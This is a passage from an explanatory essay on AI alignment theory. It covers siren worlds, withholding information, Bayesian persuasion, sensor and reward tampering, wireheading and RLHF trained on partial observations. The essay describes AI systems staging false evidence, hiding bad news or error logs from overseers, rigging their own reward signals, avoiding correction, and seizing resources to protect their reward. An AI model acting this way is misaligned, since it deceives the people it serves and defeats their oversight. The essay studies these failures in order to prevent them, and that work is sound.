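One candidate is *heavy-tailed* error, where enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normal. When they follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated at the top end. In the paper's worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

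The relationship between the errors and the goal also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, a very high measurement is much more likely to come from a large error than from a good outcome.

### Siren worlds

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an extreme case of this kind. A *siren world* is a possible future that looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible features. Armstrong first imagines a malicious AI designing one, then points out that a search through all possible futures for the one that looks best could find a siren world that nobody designed.

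For example, suppose one treatment plan in a million is a siren, with a score of 10 and a true value of −10, and the carer always picks the plan with the highest score.

| Plans searched | True value of the pick if there are no sirens | Chance that the search includes a siren | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | −5.1 |

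More searching helps at first and then does great harm. In a small sample of plans, the scores would look entirely trustworthy.

Armstrong argues that a future can win by advertising itself, even if it hides nothing sinister. People in a truly good world would not spend their days proving to an imagined inspector that they were happy, so a world built to impress the inspector would outscore it. This is a reply to the objection that good futures should outnumber sirens because a siren needs extra machinery to hide what is wrong with it. The reply is persuasive if the search is for the highest score, but much less so if any good score will do.

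Armstrong therefore suggests choosing at random among futures that seem good enough, or searching a limited set, such as the roughly 33 million futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. Whether that set is small enough depends on how rare sirens are. If one future in a million is a siren, the set would contain about 33. A smaller set would be safer but contain fewer very good futures.

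A calibrated posterior mean could also solve the problem, but only if the person knows how often sirens occur among the plans they actually see. Someone who knew that one in a million of these plans was a siren would recognize a score of 10 as too good to be true, since an ordinary plan almost never scores that high. They would estimate the plan's value at close to −10 and reject it. But if an AI selects the plans to maximize the person's estimate, sirens will be far more common than one in a million, and the AI will favor the ones whose scores are low enough for the person to believe.

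## Raising an estimate by withholding information

An AI can raise a person's estimate without showing them anything false. For example, Ana's carer could send only the pictures in which her father smiles. On his bad days, she would then hear nothing and expect a utility of 7 instead of 1.

This is *blinding*, which means removing or coarsening observations so that bad facts do not lower the valuer's estimate. *Fooling* means producing observations that lead the valuer to a belief better than the facts warrant, as a staged smile does. A careful valuer can sometimes catch fooling by checking whether the evidence is genuine. That check is useless against blinding, because everything the valuer sees is genuine. Hiding an observation O raises the estimate whenever

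E_valuer[U(L) | silence] > E_valuer[U(L) | O],

so the incentive to hide bad news depends on how the valuer interprets silence.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have argued that hiding bad news should fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with no competitors who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie but can make a vague promise, such as "at least six", or say nothing.

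If buyers assumed that a silent seller's box held the average of 50 apples, every seller with more than 50 would announce the number and charge more. The remaining boxes would then hold at most 50 apples and 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would announce their numbers too. This continues until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. Vague promises fail in the same way. A seller with seven apples would promise at least seven, so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers therefore assume the smallest number consistent with what the seller says, and the seller does best by revealing the true number.

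In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. When buyers respond sensibly to every possible report, the salesman reveals everything that bears on their decision.

Blinding would be pointless if people could treat AI systems this way. But the argument holds only if the informed party knows the facts, the audience knows that it does, disclosure is free and easy to verify, and the audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

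### When hiding bad news works

The most important reason the argument can fail is doubt about whether the other party knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation, from Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

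The apple boxes show how little doubt it takes. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and with probability q the seller hasn't counted them and has nothing to disclose. Sellers who have counted stay silent if they have fewer than t apples. At the cutoff, a seller gains nothing by speaking, so buyers must value a silent box at exactly t. A silent box is either uncounted, with 50 apples on average, or counted and below the cutoff, with t/2 on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

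t = [50q + (t/2)(1 − q)(t/100)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)],

and solving for t gives t = 100√q / (1 + √q).

| Chance that the seller hasn't counted | Informed sellers stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 apples |
| 1% | 9 apples |
| 10% | 24 apples |
| 50% | 41 apples |

If buyers think there is a 10% chance that a seller hasn't counted the apples in a box, a seller who knows that it holds five can keep quiet and sell it as if it held 24. The buyers aren't making a mistake by paying this price, because they overvalue the boxes with hidden low counts and undervalue the uncounted ones, and the errors cancel on average. Similar doubt often benefits AI systems. If an AI reviews a long contract and reports no problems, the client may not know whether it found none or left some out.

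Withholding sometimes comes to light later. Kwon's article describes cases in which investors learn bad news from another source and managers then reveal that things are not as bad as feared. The timing shows that the managers had been withholding information.

Withholding information can also work when disclosure is costly. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose only sufficiently good news. In one version of the model, investors know that the manager is informed and that disclosure is costly. If certifying a count cost as much as ten apples, sellers with fewer than 20 would stay silent. Buyers would value an uncertified box at ten apples, which is also what a seller with 20 would have left after paying for the certificate.

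Limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only k of a salesman's N pieces of data, the salesman may present the k most favorable. Suppose a product has 20 independent test scores, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the buyer has time for three. The best three average about 90, although a typical score is 50. A skeptical buyer assumes that the other 17 are no better than the worst of the three shown, and so isn't misled on average, but never learns their actual values.

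Real people are often less skeptical than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People are unlikely to get that feedback when an AI withholds facts that never come to light.

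### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

A person who interprets all the evidence correctly can still be manipulated. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

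With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice lies between the two. It always incriminates a guilty defendant, and it incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7 and clears them with probability 4/7. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
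| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that 30 of them are innocent but cannot tell which.

The prosecutor still can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt, because of the law of total expectation. The judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as before. Only the number of convictions rises, because a probability of 0.5 is enough to convict. Out of 100 defendants, a perfect investigation would make the judge certain that 30 are guilty, while the prosecutor's investigation leads the judge to assign a probability of 0.5 to 60 defendants and convict them all.

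No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 0.6. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, each with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, the judge's average belief across all defendants is at least 0.5c. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6. By the same reasoning, a judge who required a probability of 0.9 would convict at most a third of defendants, since 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

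Whether a sender gains from shaping the evidence depends on how the sender's payoff varies with the receiver's belief. If the graph of payoff against belief is a straight line, every way of presenting the evidence gives the same average payoff. If it curves upward, revealing everything is best, and if it curves downward, revealing nothing is best. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, so revealing part of the truth is best. The payoff of an AI rewarded when a person approves its work has the same kind of jump.

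An AI that maximized the valuer's expected utility would not face this problem. The judge's utility is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge's expected utility is 0.7 with no investigation and 1 with a perfect investigation. A prosecutor rewarded for the judge's expected utility would choose the perfect investigation. The investigation that maximizes convictions leaves the judge's expected utility at 0.7, the same as with no investigation, because the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people out of every 100 defendants and gets the rest wrong.

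The result assumes the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't suppress its findings. If the prosecutor already had proof of each defendant's guilt or innocence and could choose whether to show it, the judge would treat missing proof of guilt as a sign of innocence, and the conviction rate would fall to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is realistic in many cases, such as when a tobacco company commissions an outside study or a school adopts a coarse grading scale. An AI that designs tests of its own work before anyone sees the results could be in a similar position.

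### When an assistant with the right goal hides information

The sellers and the prosecutor hide information to benefit themselves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant may also hide information from a person for that person's benefit. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is. In the partially observable version, each of them also sees only part of the world.

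An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, without knowing the true state of the world.

More information never leads a person acting alone to a worse decision if they use it well, because they can always ignore it. This isn't always true of two partners with a shared goal. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some assistance games, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere with the person's observations, even though the person is also acting optimally.

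In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The person gains 1 by installing a version that works with their other software and 0 otherwise. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list. If four are available and only one is compatible, a person with the full list has a one in four chance of choosing correctly. The assistant should remove the other three, and the person can then take the shortened list at face value.

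This is consistent with the rule that information never hurts, because a person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which ones are compatible. They could not have learned this from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, accounting for what the person can infer from knowing it. They prove that an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense always exists.

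The assistant in the example hides versions because it has private information and no other way to share it. If the assistant has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies avoids interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages will always make interference unnecessary in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

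In another of their examples, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected utility of −0.5, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only if the installation worked, and the expected utility is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may reveal a failure, whereas RLHF can reward an AI for hiding error messages.

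An assistant may also interfere to find out what a person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors. The assistant disguises one as a machine built around graphics chips, watches which one the person picks, and uses what it learns to choose for them later. This goes beyond withholding information, because the description is false. Learning what the person wants is also a much weaker defense of interference, because the assistant could ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a burden, but they prove that this reason to interfere disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

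Human error can also be a reason to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility, so people choose better options more often but make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

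With the summary, the person compares 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so they get about 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore show the summary, although the gain is small and depends on this model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

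They also simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities. The person sees one quality, the assistant may see the other, and the assistant can hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where hiding them wasted too much of what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect meant making the choice itself.

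An AI that hides information therefore doesn't necessarily have the wrong objective. The prosecutor and the CUDA assistant both withhold facts, and both policies still work if the other party knows about them. But the judge reaches no more correct verdicts than with no investigation, while the person with the shortened list installs software that works. Someone who sees only the list can't make that comparison. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. The person could then ask for the missing versions and check why the assistant left them out.

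## Agents that tamper with their own sensors or rewards

An AI also learns about the world through evidence, and its reward may depend on that evidence. Suppose the designers of Ana's carer reward it according to what its own camera shows. The carer can then earn the maximum reward by holding a photograph of a smiling man in front of the lens, even if nobody else sees the photograph. This is *sensor tampering*, which means changing a sensor's reading without changing what the sensor is meant to measure.

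When an agent takes control of its own reward, researchers call it *wireheading*. The name comes from experiments published in 1954, in which rats neglected their food to press a bar that sent current into the pleasure centers of their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the reward measures what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. A better specification helps in those cases, but not when the agent can interfere with the measurement itself.

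### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Everything their agents observe passes through a *delusion box*, which runs a program the agent supplies. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step to see whatever it likes. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ mainly in what they maximize.

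A *reinforcement-learning agent* maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation, so it programs the box to deliver 1 every time. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that it has such a box, and that it would average a reward of r if it had the box but didn't use it. Its expected reward per step is at least p if it uses the box, and at most pr + (1 − p) if it doesn't, since the reward in a world with no box can't exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box if p > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, a probability above two thirds is enough, and the agent can become more certain by exploring.

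A *goal-seeking agent* receives its utility once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and the utility halves with every step of delay. If the goal takes ten steps to reach honestly and three to fake with the box, faking it yields 128 times as much utility. The agent will therefore try the box even if it assigns only a 1% chance to the box existing.

A *prediction-seeking agent* gains utility by correctly predicting its next observation, so it sets the box to show something easy to predict, such as the same blank image forever.

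A *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. This agent does not keep using the box, because the box can show it only the output of its own program, and it learns nothing about the outside world from that output.

Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments, not full proofs, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The first three agents' objectives depend only on what they observe and how well they predict it, and the box controls what they observe. The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to blind itself, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. A carer of this kind could know that Ana's father was ill and have no reason to act on it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number around ten quadrillion, far more than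 it could get in the grid without tampering.

### A utility function over the agent's own model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to keep an agent out of the box. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the hidden states of that model. If h is the history of actions and observations, q the learned model and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility of h is

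u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

This looks like an estimate objective with the agent in the valuer's place, but it gives the agent no reason to fool itself as the carer fooled Ana. Ana could be fooled only because she was mistaken about what the carer did, and an agent knows its own actions. When it considers entering the box, its model predicts both the false picture and the unchanged facts behind it. By the law of total expectation, its later estimates will average out to the expected value of those facts, so it can't expect to gain from the false picture. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* relies on the same property when it replaces a hidden reward with the agent's expectation of that reward, which leaves expected utility unchanged.

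An agent that overwrites its own observations also loses information it needs. In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its view of the switch, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. By contrast, an agent that scored 1 for matching the setting it *sees* could overwrite its view with its own guess and score 1 every time.

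Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples and offers no general proof. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned all the rules would no longer need to observe the world, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by entering the box.

Specifying the goal is a bigger difficulty, because designers have to write the utility function before they know what model the agent will learn. If they write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. Even a correct match can later stop being correct. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a belief inside a machine is only a list of numbers. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably well" today and "probably ill"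 after further training, and a reward function that still used the old meaning would reward the opposite behavior.

The approach also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a good answer for gross errors, which designers would probably notice, but it is less reassuring for a model that is right about almost everything except whether a picture is genuine or staged.

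### Judging plans by the present utility function

An agent can also tamper with whatever turns its observations or beliefs into a score. Suppose the carer's software contains a module that returns 10 when Ana's father is well and 0 when he is ill, and the carer can edit it. The carer could leave him ill and make the module always return 10. A carer that rates plans by the score it predicts the module will return gives this plan a 10. A carer that rates plans by applying the current module to the predicted outcome gives it a 0, because the father would still be ill.

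*Stable Pointers to Value II* calls the second kind an *observation-utility agent*, a term that goes back to the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. The first carer maximizes the expected value of R_later(s) and the second maximizes the expected value of R_now(s), where s is the future state and R is the scoring function, so rewriting R_later does not raise the second carer's score.

Everitt and colleagues study the same idea in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards directly.

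| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as though it would always keep it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds |
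| Treats what the user wants as a hidden variable | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row, which judges plans by its present standards, has no reason to corrupt its reward function, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from correcting that function. The third agent's planning ignores the effect of future corrections, so the agent is easy to correct, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

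Neither design protects the sensors. *Stable Pointers to Value II* notes that an observation-utility agent learning to build bridges from camera images still has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The agent's current scoring function would give the fake video a high score. An agent that can tamper with both its sensors and its scoring module needs Hibbard's safeguard as well as this one.

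### Easy and hard wireheading

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the *easy problem of wireheading*, in which the AI deludes itself by hacking whatever feeds it rewards. Designers can prevent this if they have a utility function to build in. The *hard problem* arises when they don't have one and have to refer to a person's judgment instead. The AI's goal then depends on how much the person likes the result, and the AI can often change that by manipulating the person.

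Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by the part of the process that the agent changes, and most of their categories correspond to Demski's.

| Type of tampering | What the agent changes | Example | Demski's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering | The program that computes the reward | The carer edits its scoring module | Easy wireheading |
| Feedback tampering | The human feedback that trains or updates the program | The carer influences the ratings that Ana gives it | Hard wireheading |
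| Input tampering | The information that the program receives about the world | A self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived | No direct equivalent |

The 2021 revision of the paper counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering, because both end up changing the function the agent maximizes. The distinction still matters in design, because a designer can have the agent consult today's copy of a program but has no such copy of Ana's judgment.

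Demski later suggested that delusion boxes, too, have an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the agent's model includes the box. The agent won't plan to enter it, and if it enters by accident, it gets no credit as long as it knows what has happened. In the hard version, some situations work like delusion boxes without the agent recognizing them, because no agent has a perfect model of the real world. It isn't clear how to guarantee that the agent avoids those situations.

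### Learning a utility function without rigging the evidence

If designers can't write down a utility function, they could have the agent learn one from the rewards it receives. But the agent might then manipulate its evidence so that it learns a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example from chess. An agent believes there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. If its reward sensor works properly, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent avoids it. But suppose the agent can jam the sensor at 1. If it then loses, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost position, treat that reward as genuine and conclude that losing is good. If the agent evaluates the plan using that future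 belief, the plan is worth 1, so it jams the sensor and loses on purpose.

*Value reinforcement learning* prevents this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward r in a situation s in two ways. B(r | s) comes from its model of what its sensors will report, and C(r | s) comes from its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every situation the action could lead to. When the sensor is jammed and the game is lost, B assigns a probability of 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan.

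Any action that the rule allows satisfies

Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

for every candidate utility function u. The left side is the average of what the agent expects to believe about u after seeing its reward, and the right side is what it believes now. An action can't shift the agent's expected belief, though the reward it actually observes can still change its mind. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: seeing milk should affect a person's belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Under this rule, the value of an action a reduces to

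Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_u C(u) u(s),

in which the reward no longer appears. The agent maximizes expected utility over states, as Hibbard's agents do.

One advantage is that designers don't need to list the possible forms of tampering. In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a delusion that gave it the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. However, the theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the two predictions must already agree wherever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the predictions in a few situations that designers know are free of tampering.

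The proof also assumes that the person who gives the rewards sees the true state of the world, but Ana sees only pictures. Whether the rule would stop a carer from staging a smile depends on what the carer already believes about her utility. If the carer gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that Ana wants her father to be well, a staged smile that is certain to please her violates the rule. If the carer has already concluded that Ana's utility is just her own verdict, the two predictions agree and the rule allows the staged smile.

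### A message and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent will have trouble avoiding the conclusion that its goal is the sending of the reward itself. A reward indicates that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. That something may have been the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

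Their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which tries to maximize it. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can write a 1 on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. No test could refute the second, because rewards reach the agent only through the camera.

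The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at generating hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of experiments rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. An agent could gain enough power to secure its reward against all interference.
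6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two lead the agent to take all the energy people need to survive and use it to protect its camera.

A rough calculation shows how strong a bias would have to be to break the third assumption. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, the agent cares about the next 1,000 days, and it loses a full day's reward by running the paper test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 on each of the remaining 999 days, or about 400 in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent assigns that hypothesis a probability above 0.6/400, or about 0.15%. An agent that cared about only the next ten days would need to assign it a probability above 0.6/3.6, or about 17%. This is why *myopia*, which means designing agents to care only about the near future, is one of five remedies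 that Cohen and colleagues discuss, though they have concerns about all of them. The others are imitating people, avoiding risk, inferring goals from human behavior, and *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from the better end of a range of ordinary actions.

The main objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Rewards strengthen whatever patterns of thought led to them during training, and those patterns might give the agent a goal such as winning at chess or collecting diamonds. A monk can understand that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he wants. Likewise, an agent could understand exactly where its reward comes from and have no interest in seizing it.

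*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up essay by Cohen, replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to form hypotheses about what produces reward in each game and act on them. An agent that performs well across many settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen sees no reason it would do so only in games.

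This reply shows that a capable agent can pursue reward, but not that reward is what it ultimately wants. The monk could also learn to play video games for points without ultimately wanting points. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that designers explicitly build to plan for the highest predicted reward. For agents that acquire their goals in training, Demski defends the weaker claim that rewards cannot train wireheading away. An agent that aims at the reward process itself will always collect at least as much reward as an equally capable one that aims at what the designers intended, so training never favors the second agent. Demski's labeled examples of bridges have the same flaw. Critics answer that training might still instill good goals before the agent understands how its rewards arise, and that these goals might persist. Whether this happens is an empirical question about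 how neural networks learn.

### When the input is a person's verdict

Suppose Ana's carer has all of these safeguards. It computes utility from an accurate model of the world and judges every plan by its present utility function. But its designers didn't know how to specify her father's health, so they defined utility as how well Ana believes he is. Her belief is a hidden variable, and the carer has reason to track it accurately. The carer won't feed itself false reports that Ana is content, because they wouldn't change her belief, but it will stage smiles for her because those make her more confident that her father is well.

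The carer still has an incentive to deceive Ana, though it no longer has one to deceive itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the general problem that an agent has an incentive to influence a person's feedback when it learns its reward function from that person and maximizes it at the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent whose reward passes through a person also has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it.

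One response is to have the person approve each action separately, so that the AI never plans ahead to win approval later. *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls such systems *approval-directed agents* and raises two doubts about them. The AI would have to rely on a learned model of the person's judgment, and that model might be wrong. The AI might also be unable to compete with systems that do plan ahead.

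In another response, shown in the last row of the rocks-and-diamonds table, the agent treats what the user wants as a hidden variable and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent wants to influence the feedback only to make it more informative. It could still do this in harmful ways, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user. The approach also requires a rule for how feedback depends on what the user wants, including when the agent has tampered with the feedback. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the rule from data within the model. If the rule treats Ana's approval of a staged picture as real evidence that her father is well, the carer will keep staging smiles.

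## Learning from people who see only part of what happened

To infer what people want from their feedback, standard RLHF assumes that someone who compares two pieces of work saw everything that happened in both. Lang and colleagues work out what the training rewards when that assumption is false. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a computer while its user sees only a log of the results.

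### What the comparisons teach

A *trajectory* s is the sequence of states that the world passes through while the assistant works. Each state has a reward, and the *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The true score J(π) of a policy π is the average return of the trajectories it produces, which is the latent objective in new notation.

The usual model of human comparisons says that a person prefers trajectory s to trajectory s′ with probability

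σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is larger for people who choose more consistently. Two equally good trajectories each win half the time, and the better one wins more often as the gap grows. Each gap gives a different probability, so anyone who knows the probabilities can work backward to the gaps. The gaps determine G up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best. With enough comparisons, a person who sees everything therefore reveals all that the training needs.

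Now suppose the person sees only the observations o. They assign a probability B(s | o) to each trajectory that might lie behind o. Lang and colleagues put these numbers in a *belief matrix* B, with a row for each possible sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the column of returns gives the return that the person expects after seeing o:

(B·G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s).

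For example, a person who sees a log might think it equally likely to come from a trajectory worth 1 or one worth −5. The log's row of B then has ½ in those two trajectories' columns and 0 elsewhere, so the person values the log at −2. They prefer log o to log o′ with probability σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

Standard RLHF ignores this second formula and interprets the choices with the first one. If each trajectory s always produces the same observations O(s), the return function it learns is, up to a constant,

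G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

Reinforcement learning then maximizes the estimate objective J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, standard RLHF trains the assistant to produce trajectories that look good.

The derivation fails if the observations are partly random. The training system then has only the choice probability averaged over the logs the person might have seen. Because σ is nonlinear, applying its inverse to this average does not give the average return.

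### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single trajectory, the *overestimation error* is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the *underestimation error* is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Averaging them over the trajectories that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults that a policy can have compared with a reference policy:

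- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better, and people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference. People underestimate it less, but it does worse.

Staged smiles are an example of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail. The advisor learns more than they would from a 15-minute summary, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

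Their theorem compares a policy π* that is truly optimal but does not maximize J_obs with a policy π_obs that maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal. If each state always produces the same observation, π_obs must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to π*, or both.

In the proof, moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the evaluation error Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must rise. This means that Ē⁺ has gone up or Ē⁻ has gone down. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

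The theorem also covers *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO belongs to a family of methods that maximize an implicit reward function, the one that best fits people's choices. When those choices are based on partial views, that function again yields G_obs.

The only property of RLHF that the proof uses is that it maximizes J_obs. A later paper, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), restates the result for AI agents in general and calls the gain in apparent performance a *deceptive advantage*. However, the theorem does not establish intent, because a policy can meet either definition without representing anyone's beliefs, as long as training favored whatever raised the estimate.

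### Hiding errors from a trusting person

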